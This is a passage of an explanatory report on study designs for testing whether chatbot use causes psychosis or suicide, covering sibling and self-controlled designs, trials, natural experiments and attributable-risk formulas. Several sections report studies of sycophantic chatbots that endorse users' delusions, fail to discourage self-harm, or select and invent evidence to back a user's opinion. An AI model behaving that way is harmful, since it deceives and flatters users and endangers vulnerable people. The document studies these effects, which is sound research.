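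Errors in measuring chatbot use matter more when comparing siblings than when comparing unrelated people. Siblings often have similar habits, so many of the apparent differences between them may be mistakes. Suppose use really differs in 150 pairs, with the harmed sibling using chatbots more in 100 and the unharmed sibling in 50, so the true odds ratio is 2. If another 50 pairs appear to differ only because one sibling misremembered, and these split evenly, the totals become 125 and 75, and the odds ratio falls to about 1.7.

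Chatbots are also so new that siblings of different ages are hard to compare. Someone who is 28 in December 2026 was 24 when ChatGPT appeared and had passed through several high-risk years without it, while a brother of 19 has had access since he was 15. Researchers would have to compare them either at different ages or in different calendar years. Twins avoid this problem, but few pairs will include a twin with psychosis and also differ clearly in chatbot use.

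Sibling comparisons don't remove causes that affect only one child, such as a head injury, drug use or a bereavement, and, as with cannabis, they don't remove reverse causation. One sibling's illness may also change the other's behaviour. For example, a sister who watches her brother's breakdown may stop using chatbots, and a later survey would then exaggerate the difference in their use. Researchers can look for family confounding by comparing unrelated people, half-siblings and full siblings. If the association is weaker among closer relatives, shared family causes probably explain part of it, though measurement error could produce a similar pattern.

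### People as their own controls

Researchers can remove even more of the lasting differences between people by comparing each person with themselves at another time. Malcolm Maclure introduced the case-crossover study in 1991 to investigate what triggers sudden events such as heart attacks. Researchers compare a person's exposure just before the event with their exposure in an earlier period.

In a hypothetical study of 200 patients with a first psychotic episode, 60 used a chatbot heavily in the week before the episode but not in a comparison week three months earlier, and 30 did the reverse. The other 110 used it heavily in both weeks or in neither, so they don't affect the odds ratio, which is 60 / 30 = 2.

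Paddy Farrington introduced the self-controlled case series in 1995, initially to study vaccines. This design also includes only people who had the event, but it compares how often events occur during exposed and unexposed time across a whole observation period. Suppose 100 people with schizophrenia each had one relapse in a year and each used a chatbot heavily for three months of it. If the chatbot had no effect, about 25 relapses should fall during heavy use. If 40 do, the rate during heavy use is 40 / 300 relapses per person-month, compared with 60 / 900 at other times, and the relative risk is 2.

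Both designs control for everything about a person that stays the same over the period, such as genes, childhood and a long-standing diagnosis. According to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, this includes characteristics that nobody has measured. Bach and colleagues used a design of this kind to study 3,770 Swedish adults with a history of psychosis who started taking a stimulant or the related drug atomoxetine. They counted 493 admissions for psychosis in the six months before treatment and 470 in the six months after it, a rate ratio of 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.08). Any differences between patients who took these drugs and patients who didn't could not distort the result, because everybody in the study took one.

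*Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* explains that these designs work best for intermittent exposures and events that begin abruptly. Chatbot use and psychosis often meet neither condition. Among the 64 accounts in Morrin and colleagues' collection that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months. Someone who uses a chatbot for four hours every day has no unexposed weeks for comparison. A delusion may develop over months, so researchers may not know which week to count as the start.

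The date chosen for the start of an illness can determine the direction of the error. Daniel's heavy use began after his first suspicions but before his hospital stay. If researchers date his illness from the first suspicions, its onset comes before the heavy use, which makes the chatbot look protective. If they date it from his admission, its onset comes during the heavy use, which makes the chatbot look harmful. A group of patients like Daniel would produce one of these errors even if the chatbot had no effect.

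Other things can change at the same time as chatbot use. Shah and Morrin's patient, a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history, took psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, slept about five hours in total over six nights, and spent much of that time talking to ChatGPT. Comparing that week with an ordinary one would remove the influence of his genes and upbringing, but not of the drugs or the lost sleep. Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause.

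An episode can also change later use. The hospital treating this patient wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Suppose 100 people use a harmless chatbot heavily until each has an episode at some point during the year, and then stop on medical advice. All 100 episodes would occur during heavy use and none in the months without it, so a self-controlled case series would find an enormous effect. If episodes lead people to use the chatbot more, the study can underestimate the risk instead. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* gives the example of road accidents, after which people take painkillers. The accidents cluster in the days before exposure, which makes the painkillers look safer than they are.

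A graph of events before and after the start of exposure can reveal such problems. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* reports fewer hospital admissions than usual in the 28 days before vaccination, probably because people who had just been ill postponed the vaccine, so the researchers treated those 28 days separately. Bach and colleagues found no such dip, with 514 admissions in the first half of the year before treatment and 493 in the second. For chatbots, a rise in sick days or calls to doctors just before heavy use begins would suggest that illness came first.

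Growth in chatbot use biases case-crossover studies, because people are more likely to be heavy users in a recent week than in an earlier one. Researchers can correct for this by making the same comparison in people who stayed well. If 45 of them used a chatbot heavily only in the later week and 30 only in the earlier one, the general trend accounts for a ratio of 1.5. Dividing the patients' odds ratio of 2 by 1.5 gives about 1.3. This method, called a case-time-control design, assumes that the trend would have been the same in patients as in everyone else.

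The standard self-controlled case series is unsuitable for deaths by suicide because it requires observing people after the event. *A self-controlled case series study to measure the risk of SARS-CoV-2 infection* notes that this requirement tends not to be met when the outcome is often fatal. A case-crossover study uses only the time before the event. Because suicide attempts have a definite date, this design could show whether long conversations cluster in the hours before an attempt, but not whether they contributed to it, since a sudden crisis might cause both.

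These designs are most promising for studying relapses among people who use chatbots in short bursts, wear a sleep tracker and report their symptoms every few days. Researchers could then compare weeks with similar sleep and symptoms but different amounts of chatbot use. The designs are poorly suited to studying a first episode that develops gradually in someone who uses a chatbot every day.

### National trends in psychosis and suicide

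If chatbots cause many cases, incidence should rise as use spreads. Researchers can check this with national statistics alone. Because the statistics cover everyone, it doesn't matter who chooses to use chatbots. But any other change over the same years could produce or hide a rise.

If 4% of adults use chatbots heavily and this increases their risk of psychosis by half, national incidence would rise by only 2%, from 26.6 to 27.1 per 100,000. Since people adopted chatbots gradually, the rise might be spread over four years, at about 0.5% a year. In Ontario, incidence among people aged 14 to 20 rose by an average of 1.8% a year between 1997 and 2023. A slight change in that older trend could easily conceal the effect of chatbots or be mistaken for it.

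Suicide has the same problem. American suicide rates rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018 and have stayed near record highs since, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). Chatbots cannot explain that rise, because ChatGPT was released four years after it ended, but whatever did cause it may still be affecting the rate.

Some trends within countries also began too early for chatbots to have caused them. *Evolving sex-specific trends in mental health-related emergency department visits (2010–2023)* covers 643 French hospitals and finds that men's visits for non-affective psychosis have increased relative to women's since 2016. Someone who looked only at the years after 2022 might attribute this trend to men's use of chatbots.

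The pandemic makes it hard to choose a baseline. *Changes in youth public psychiatric service utilization during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that emergency visits and hospital stays for psychiatric conditions among young Italians fell from 10.67 per 100,000 a week before the pandemic to 4.05 during the first lockdown, then rose to 8.03. A study that used the lockdown as its baseline would find that the rate had nearly doubled, even though it was still about a quarter below its pre-pandemic level. People who avoided hospitals in 2020 may also have been diagnosed later, which would move cases into the years when chatbots were spreading.

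The way illnesses are diagnosed also changes over time. The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases, ICD-11, came into effect in January 2022, less than a year before ChatGPT's release, and countries are adopting it at different times. Publicity about AI-associated psychosis may also lead families to seek help sooner. Recorded incidence could therefore rise even if no more people were falling ill.

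Comparing groups with different levels of use is more informative than a single national trend. Parikh and colleagues report that 73% of American adults without a high school diploma rarely or never use AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. If heavy use caused psychosis, incidence should rise faster among graduates than among people of the same age without a diploma, all else being equal. A similar rise in both groups, or one that began before 2022, would suggest another cause. Even a faster rise among graduates would not show that the graduates who became ill had used chatbots.

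### Getting access to usage data

Nearly all these designs depend on knowing who used which chatbot, when and for how long. Questionnaires are the easiest source, but people are bad at estimating how much they use technology. Companies have exact records but treat them as proprietary. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with pharmaceutical and environmental research, where governments require companies to report data that independent researchers can use. They propose mandatory data sharing, independent audits and registries of AI exposure.

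Company records alone would not be enough because they include only users. Parikh and colleagues compare relying on them to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. Researchers would have to link usage to health records and find comparable people who use chatbots little or not at all. The company might not have to hand over any conversations. For a first study, each consenting person's daily minutes of use, the times of day they used the chatbot and the model that answered might be enough.

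Small studies show that linking is feasible when a company cooperates. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* matched survey answers to the company's usage records for all 205 participants, users of a mental health app. Everyone had completed at least five sessions and responded to an emailed invitation, so the study could not compare them with non-users or with people who tried the app once and gave up.

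Researchers in the European Union have two possible legal routes to chatbot data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act allows approved researchers to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. It covers only services that the European Commission has designated, so researchers would first have to check whether a particular chatbot is designated, and whether the designation covers all of it or only its search function. Alternatively, the General Data Protection Regulation entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, which they can give to researchers. Neither route provides medical diagnoses, for which researchers would need separate permission.

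Donated data are easier to obtain than a company's full records, but people who volunteer their data may differ from other users. Without identifying anybody, a company could tell researchers how the donors' average use compares with that of all users of the same age and country. If donors used the chatbot three times as much, researchers would know not to treat them as typical.

### The designs and the explanations they address

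The table assumes that researchers carry out each design well and have accurate data on use.

| Design | Coincidence | Earlier illness and other lasting differences | Early illness leading to heavy use | Selective reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort linked to health records | Tested against people who use chatbots less | Reduced by adjustment, but unmeasured differences remain | Reduced if use is measured before the first symptoms | Removed if few people drop out |
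| Case-control study in first-episode clinics | Tested against people without psychosis | Reduced by adjustment, but unmeasured differences remain | A major problem unless use is measured before the first symptoms | Mostly removed if clinics recruit every new patient, but recall may be biased |
| Sibling comparison | Tested against the well sibling | Removed where siblings share the cause | Remains | Removed if families come from national records |
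| Case-crossover study | Tested against an earlier period | Removed if the difference is constant | Remains, and may be severe | Reduced if researchers include every case |
| Self-controlled case series | Tested against the person's unexposed time | Removed if the difference is constant | Remains, and may be severe | Reduced if researchers include every case |
| National trends | Tested against earlier years, but other causes also change | Removed for individuals, but not for changes in the whole population | Removed, because individual use is not compared | Press selection removed, but changes in diagnosis remain |

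## Using randomised trials and changes to the product

In a randomised trial, chance determines how people use chatbots, whereas in all the observational designs something about the people or their circumstances does. If a coin toss decides whether Daniel gets an agreeable chatbot or one that questions him, his anxiety at 17 can't influence which one he gets, and neither can the sleeplessness and suspicion that came before his breakdown. Random assignment therefore removes reverse causation and confounding, including confounding by things nobody thought to measure. Chance may still put more of the vulnerable people in one group, but large imbalances become unlikely as the groups grow, and the confidence interval allows for them.

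This protection applies only when researchers compare people by the group the coin toss assigned them to. Suppose Daniel gets the questioning chatbot, becomes suspicious of it, and switches to the agreeable one a week before his parents take him to hospital. He still counts in the questioning group. If researchers moved him, his illness would determine his group, and reverse causation would return. But switching makes the groups' experiences more alike. If it halves the difference in risk between them, the trial needs roughly four times as many people.

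### Why rarity defeats ordinary trials

The number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is approximately:

people per group = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₂ − r₁)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' risks, and 7.85 comes from the 80% chance and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The table uses a background rate of 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 people a year and assumes everyone stays in the trial for a year.

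| True relative risk | People per group | Expected first episodes in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89,000 | 24 and 47 |
| 1.5 | 295,000 | 78 and 118 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 million | 430 and 520 |
| 1.05 | 24 million | 6,400 and 6,800 |

No university could recruit 590,000 people for a year to detect a relative risk of 1.5, but trials of people at much higher risk could be far smaller. Among the 334 people at clinical high risk in the cannabis study, 16.2% became psychotic within two years. If a less agreeable chatbot reduced that to 10.8%, a trial with about 625 people per group would probably detect it. Relapse is even more common. If a quarter of people with a psychotic illness relapse each year, about 370 people per group would be enough to detect a reduction of a third. Both trials would address much of the worry about vulnerable users, but neither would show whether chatbots make previously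 healthy people ill.

### Experiments that only companies could run

A company with a billion users could randomly assign people to two versions of its model and compare the groups' health. If only heavy users are harmed, and they make up 13.4% of users, a 50% increase in their risk raises the average risk by 6.7%. Detecting that increase would take nearly 14 million people per group. Limiting the trial to people who were already heavy users would reduce this to 295,000 per group. The company would have to identify them before assigning the versions, because an agreeable version might turn light users into heavy ones.

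Companies could also release a new model four weeks early to a randomly chosen group of users. With a four-week gap, detecting a relative risk of 1.5 would require about 3.8 million people per group. Researchers would have to keep counting diagnoses for months afterwards, since half of patients wait more than 14 weeks for treatment. This design could detect only harm that develops quickly.

The company would also need to know who became ill. Participants could agree to let independent researchers link their assigned version to their health records, without sharing their conversations. Errors in the records would matter even if they were equally common in both groups. If the safer group's records contained one false diagnosis for every true one, and the other group's records contained the same number of false diagnoses, a true relative risk of 1.5 would appear as 1.25, and the trial would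 need about 530,000 people per group.

Counting users whom the company's own detection system flags for possible psychosis would be cheaper. About 2.4 million people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.077% in a single week. But the model's replies affect what people write. A user may describe a delusion at length if the replies are encouraging and say nothing about it if they are sceptical. The number of flags would then differ between the groups even if both versions left people equally ill.

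Consent is the main ethical difficulty. OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) says that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on emotional well-being. People who are already suspicious may decline, so the result might not apply to them, but the comparison among volunteers would still be fair. It would be wrong to assign people to a version the company believes is more dangerous. The case for random assignment is much stronger when a company would release either version and doesn't know which is safer, because otherwise it would change the model for everyone and learn little about the effect on their health.

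A trial would also need independent monitors who could stop it early, and a plan for participants who showed signs of illness. If staff withdrew those participants to protect them, researchers would have to count the withdrawals as an outcome, or the results would understate the harm.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Published trials have studied more common outcomes, such as loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the full report of one of the best-known trials, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of task (personal topics, practical topics or no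 set topic). The 981 people who finished exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

On average, these participants were less lonely at the end but also socialised less. Everyone had used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether either change would have happened without one. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a smaller trial that included groups without a chatbot. Researchers assigned 296 first-year students to text another student, talk to a supportive chatbot or write one sentence a day in a journal. After two weeks, only the students who had texted another person were less lonely, and the chatbot had done no better than the journal. We can fairly conclude that the chatbot was worse at easing loneliness than a fellow student, but not that it made anybody lonelier.

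The most quoted finding of the OpenAI and MIT trial is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This finding is observational, even though the trial was randomised, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but participants decided how long to talk beyond the daily five minutes. A small number talked for far longer than the rest. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The finding has the same weaknesses as a survey of heavy users, although the researchers did measure loneliness at the start.

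The comparisons between voice and text are also less reliable than they look, because the researchers adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot, and the assigned voice could itself have affected that. After this adjustment, participants who used either voice reported less loneliness and dependence than those who used text. But the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. If an engaging voice keeps people talking, and long conversations make them lonelier, adjusting for time removes some of the voice's harm from the estimate.

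The comparison also leaves out the 1,558 people who did not finish. If participants who became unhappy with an engaging voice were especially likely to drop out, the comparison would make that voice look too good.

### Trials of sycophantic and affectionate chatbots

Trials that vary how agreeable the chatbot is test the proposed cause more directly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to talk to a chatbot for eight rounds about a quarrel from their own lives. The researchers assigned half of them a sycophantic version, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. On a seven-point scale, those participants rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other half did, and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more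 and were more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues found similar effects across personality types and attitudes to AI, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. That seems right for quarrels, but the trial provides little evidence about people prone to psychosis, because the researchers chose minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

Other experiments suggest how a chatbot's agreement changes users' beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out the hidden rule behind number sequences. When a chatbot gave them examples that fitted their guess, they became more confident and were less likely to discover the rule than people who saw random examples of the true rule. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of beginners' mistaken beliefs than a highly sycophantic one did. A chatbot could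 therefore do harm by leaving a user's mistake uncorrected, even if it introduced no new ideas.

Longer trials have found smaller or more mixed effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent as much time with others and their mood was no worse. They were more certain of their views than people with the challenging chatbot, but not significantly more than people with the neutral chatbot. Part of the difference between the effects of an agreeable and a critical chatbot may therefore come from the criticism.

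These participants had at most 12 conversations, and no memory carried over from one to the next. Many of the reported cases involved hours of use a day with a chatbot that could refer back to a shared story.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user. They adjusted the model's internal activity, which let them set the dose precisely. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. The versions that sought a relationship increased people's sadness at parting from the chatbot by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points. These versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression,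 anxiety and well-being.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is relevant because many reported delusions include a conviction that the chatbot is conscious. But most participants still thought that AI was not conscious, and plenty of healthy people think it might be. The moderately affectionate version produced more attachment than the most affectionate one. Researchers who assume that harm rises steadily with the dose could therefore miss it if they test only the extremes.

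### From a changed belief to psychosis

None of these trials could have measured psychosis itself. At the background rate, we would expect about 0.08 first episodes in total across the three longer ones (OpenAI and MIT, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues). To apply the trials' results to psychosis, we have to assume that a chatbot that changes loneliness or confidence also changes the risk of psychosis.

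That assumption is worth taking seriously because delusions involve excessive certainty, and a lonely person has fewer friends to question a strange idea. A small change in the average can also have a large effect at the extremes. Suppose that proneness to delusion follows a bell curve, and that the 26.6 people per 100,000 with the highest levels become psychotic in a given year. A chatbot that raised everyone's level by 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effect on social satisfaction in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, would roughly double the number of people who became psychotic. An increase of 0.05 standard deviations would add about 20%. Kirk and colleagues could not rule out an effect of that size on emotional health, although their trial was large and their estimate was almost exactly zero.

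But nobody has shown that satisfaction with friends, or confidence after a quarrel, lies on the same scale as delusion. A delusion persists despite contrary evidence, and the trials did not test whether participants would change their minds if a friend disagreed. Reducing loneliness might not prevent psychosis either, because people lose friends as a result of the illness.

Researchers could measure outcomes closer to psychosis without enormous trials. A trial with about 1,300 people per group could detect an increase in the share with elevated scores on Buck and Maheux's screening questionnaire from 28%, as in their survey, to 33%. Researchers could also present evidence against a belief that the chatbot had encouraged, and check a month later whether participants still held that belief. A lasting difference between the groups would be much better evidence of risk than a change in confidence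 immediately after a conversation.

### Tests on models and simulated users

Some researchers avoid putting people at risk by testing only the chatbot. Elaine Shen, Jutla and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that suggested psychosis and 79 ordinary ones of similar length. Two clinicians rated the 474 answers. According to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for answers to the psychotic statements as for answers to the ordinary ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5.

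The odds ratio of 43 compares the free version's answers to psychotic statements with its answers to ordinary ones. It doesn't mean that the free version makes anyone 43 times as likely to become ill, or that it is about five times as dangerous as GPT-5. If ordinary statements almost never receive a bad answer, the ratio will be high whether the bad answers to psychotic statements are mildly clumsy or dangerous. The test also used single statements, whereas the reported cases usually involve long conversations.

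In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took long conversations from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them, replayed parts to newer and older models, and scored each model's next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, in 50% of its replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. Replies were often worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41% with 350 more messages of history.

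The researchers selected passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, which makes later models look more improved than they are. The original replies were delusional 86% of the time. Most of them came from GPT-4o, but when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, only 50% of its replies were delusional. A new model should therefore be compared with the 50%, though even that figure doesn't show how GPT-4o behaves in ordinary conversations.

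With simulated users, researchers can study both sides of the conversation. Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a person with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. In 300 conversations of ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. For *AI Psychosis* (2026), Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues built simulated users from people's Reddit posts. Delusional language increased over 34 turns when the posts came from forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, but not when they came from forums about subjects like cooking. Both kinds of user talked to a chatbot, so this comparison can't show that the chatbot caused the increase. A more relevant finding is that the increase was much smaller when the chatbot adjusted its replies to the amount of delusional language. But the simulated users were language models too, and may have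 gone along with whatever the chatbot said.

### How a perfectly rational person could be misled

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, removed human irrationality altogether. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who changes their beliefs by exactly the amount that the evidence warrants. The user wants to know whether a claim is true, and begins by thinking it equally likely to be true or false. In fact it is true. Each round has four steps:

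1. The user states an opinion, which is more likely to be whichever side they currently favour.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one piece at random. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion that the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
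4. The user updates their belief on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each piece of evidence against the claim multiplies the odds that the claim is false by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. The user becomes 99% sure that the claim is false once the pieces of evidence against it outnumber those for it by 12, because 99% certainty requires odds of 99 to 1 and 1.5¹² is about 130. This happens in roughly 0.7% of 100-round conversations with an impartial chatbot, and in half of those with a chatbot that is always sycophantic. The user's first stated opinion is a matter of chance, and the chatbot's support for it makes the user more likely to state it again.

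Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and found that a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies misled users significantly more often than an impartial one. Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still mislead users by selecting true facts. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped, but only partly. Warned users were misled most often at moderate levels of sycophancy, since they could easily recognise a chatbot that always agreed.

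This is a good argument against the idea that only foolish or ill people could be misled. It provides a possible mechanism, but no estimate of how often people become psychotic. Even the impartial chatbot's 0.7% is about 25 times the yearly incidence of psychosis. The researchers chose settings that seemed plausible. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or other sources of information. The user's false belief also differs from a delusion, because an ideal Bayesian would give it up after enough honest evidence.

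### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, people's exposure changes for a reason unrelated to their health, without researchers arranging it. Chatbot companies have created several by changing their models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, users complained that it flattered them absurdly, and the company withdrew the update after a week. In August 2025, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Many users protested, and OpenAI soon gave GPT-4o back to paying customers. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes a second wave of protest when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026.

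The April update has some advantages as a natural experiment because it was sudden, affected people regardless of their health, and ended quickly. However, its effect would be hard to detect in only a week. Even with complete health records for ChatGPT users and for similar people who used other chatbots, researchers would need about 5 million people in each group to detect a doubling of the risk of a first episode during that week, and about 85 million to detect a 20% increase. Most diagnoses would also come weeks or months later, when it would be hard to date the onset to that week. Morrin and colleagues also note that OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations in the same month, so either change could have caused any increase.

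Outages are shorter still. In an average three-hour period, about 37 of 1.2 billion users would die by suicide. Even with a complete worldwide count, only a change of about 50% or more would stand out from chance.

A national ban lasts longer and affects everyone in the country. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that Italian users' output fell substantially but soon recovered as they found ways around the block. The people most attached to a chatbot would presumably try hardest to get around a ban, so a study could miss the users who are at risk. The effect may also be too small to detect. In a country with 50 million adults, about 1,100 first episodes occur in a month. If heavy use caused 2% of them, a perfectly effective ban would prevent 22, which is less than the typical chance variation of 33.

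By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a natural experiment that counted psychotic episodes or suicides among chatbot users. Researchers have used changes in AI products to study other outcomes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) reports that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after GPT-4o's release and long before the subject was widely discussed. This suggests the model changed how people used ChatGPT, but not that it made them ill. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares negative reviews across versions of a chatbot app and finds a small group of complaints about overuse, dependency or effects on mental health.

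### A difference-in-differences study of GPT-4o's replacement

A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a group affected by a new policy or product with the change in an unaffected group. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) is a good model. Change.org gave an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before users in Australia, so the researchers could use Australia as the comparison group. They included everyone who had access to the tool, whether or not they used it, so that people's choices about using it would not distort the result.

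In August 2025, free users lost GPT-4o, while paying users soon got it back. This difference could support a similar study of psychosis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers in several countries can link health records to 5 million free users and 5 million paying users, classifying them by whether they paid before the change. They count first episodes of psychosis in the six months before August and the six months after it.

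| | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free users, who lost GPT-4o | 700 | 616 | 0.88 |
| Paying users, who got it back | 600 | 660 | 1.10 |

Recorded episodes rose by 10% among paying users, perhaps because publicity led more families to seek help. If free users had followed the same trend, they would have had 770 episodes instead of 616. The estimated effect of losing GPT-4o is therefore a ratio of 0.88 / 1.10 = 0.80 (95% confidence interval about 0.69 to 0.93), or a 20% reduction. Comparing free users alone before and after August would have given a reduction of only 12%.

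The calculation depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed the same trend if OpenAI had changed nothing. Researchers can't test this directly, but they can check whether the groups moved together in earlier periods. They could also use appendicitis as a negative control. A 20% relative fall in appendicitis would point to a change in who used health services or in how hospitals kept their records.

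The choice of comparison group can change the result. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) applied difference-in-differences to the Reddit posts of people who used AI companions, with three control groups. Users' posting increased significantly relative to one group but not to another. People also choose when to start using a companion, so the study lacked the outside event that makes August 2025 useful.

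Even the August 2025 switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would not isolate the effect of sycophancy, because the models differed in many other ways. Paying users could also choose GPT-5, which would make the free and paying groups more alike and shrink the estimated effect. Losing GPT-4o could also have hurt people who regarded it as a companion. If episodes increased among free users, distress at the loss might be the reason, even if GPT-4o had also been harmful while they were using it.

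The study would also need 5 million people in each group to have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in risk across all free users. If only the heaviest 13.4% of users benefited, and their risk fell by 20%, the average reduction would be less than 3%, and the study would need more than 300 million people in each group. Researchers would do better to include only people who were already using ChatGPT heavily before August, but they would need OpenAI's usage records to identify them.

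## Calculating attributable harm and judging a single case

The number of people chatbots harm depends on the relative risk, how common the illness is, and how many people use chatbots in the harmful way. The formulas for estimating that number are also the starting point for judging whether a chatbot harmed a particular person, but applying them to one person requires much stronger assumptions.

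### From a relative risk to a number of cases

The simplest measure is the attributable risk, also called the risk difference. In the invented city it was 10 cases per 100,000 heavy users a year, if their background rate was 50. Dividing it by the heavy users' actual risk, 60 per 100,000, gives the share of their cases that would not have occurred otherwise:

attributable fraction among the exposed = (RR − 1) / RR

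With a relative risk of 1.2, this is 0.2 / 1.2, or 17%, which is 10 of the 60 cases.

The population attributable fraction is the share of all cases, including those among people who are not heavy users. Morton Levin published the usual formula in 1953, in a paper on lung cancer:

population attributable fraction = p × (RR − 1) / (1 + p × (RR − 1))

Here p is the exposed share of the population. Suppose that 13.4% of ChatGPT's users are heavy users, as in Buck and Maheux's survey, and that heavy use has a relative risk of 1.2. The fraction is then 0.0268 / 1.0268, or 2.6%. Heavy use would account for about 8,300 of the roughly 319,000 first psychotic episodes a year among 1.2 billion users. The survey covered only young adults, so 13.4% may be too high for users of all ages.

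This calculation treats 319,000 as the total, including any cases that chatbots caused. If 319,000 is instead the number that would occur without chatbots, heavy use would add 2.68%, or about 8,600 cases. The distinction hardly matters for small effects, but with a relative risk of 3 and 30% of users exposed, chatbots would add 60% to the background number and account for 37.5% of the total.

The table shows the fraction, and the number of episodes out of 319,000, for other values.

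| Relative risk | 5% are heavy users | 13.4% are heavy users | 30% are heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0% (3,200) | 2.6% (8,300) | 5.7% (18,000) |
| 1.5 | 2.4% (7,800) | 6.3% (20,000) | 13.0% (42,000) |
| 2 | 4.8% (15,000) | 11.8% (38,000) | 23.1% (74,000) |

Nobody has measured the relative risk, so these numbers only show what different findings would imply. A real finding would also have a confidence interval. Suppose a study put the relative risk at 1.2, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.6. If 13.4% of users were heavy users, the estimate would be about 8,300 episodes caused, but the range would run from about 4,300 prevented to 24,000 caused. Quoting only the 8,300 would make the study seem far more precise than it was.

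The same method works for suicide. With a relative risk of 1.2 and 13.4% heavy users, about 2,800 of 108,000 deaths a year would be attributable to heavy use.

These are the cases that would not occur if heavy users' risk fell to that of lighter users. A company that imposed a daily limit might prevent fewer, since some people would move to another company's chatbot.

### A common mistake with adjusted figures

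Levin's formula gives the wrong answer when there is confounding, even if researchers have adjusted the relative risk correctly. In the earlier example of a million users, heavy use doubled the risk for vulnerable people and had no effect on anyone else. It caused 61.6 of 413.6 cases, or about 15%. Putting the unadjusted relative risk of 3.0 into Levin's formula gives 21%, which is too high because it includes the effect of selection. Putting in the adjusted figure of 1.9 gives 11%, which is too low because the formula doesn't account for heavy users' higher background rate.

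A different formula gives the right answer:

population attributable fraction = share of cases who are heavy users × (RR − 1) / RR

Heavy users made up 31.5% of the cases, and multiplying that by 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, gives 15%. A case-control study in first-episode clinics would directly measure the share of patients who are heavy users, though poor recall could distort it.

### Cases that chatbots prevent

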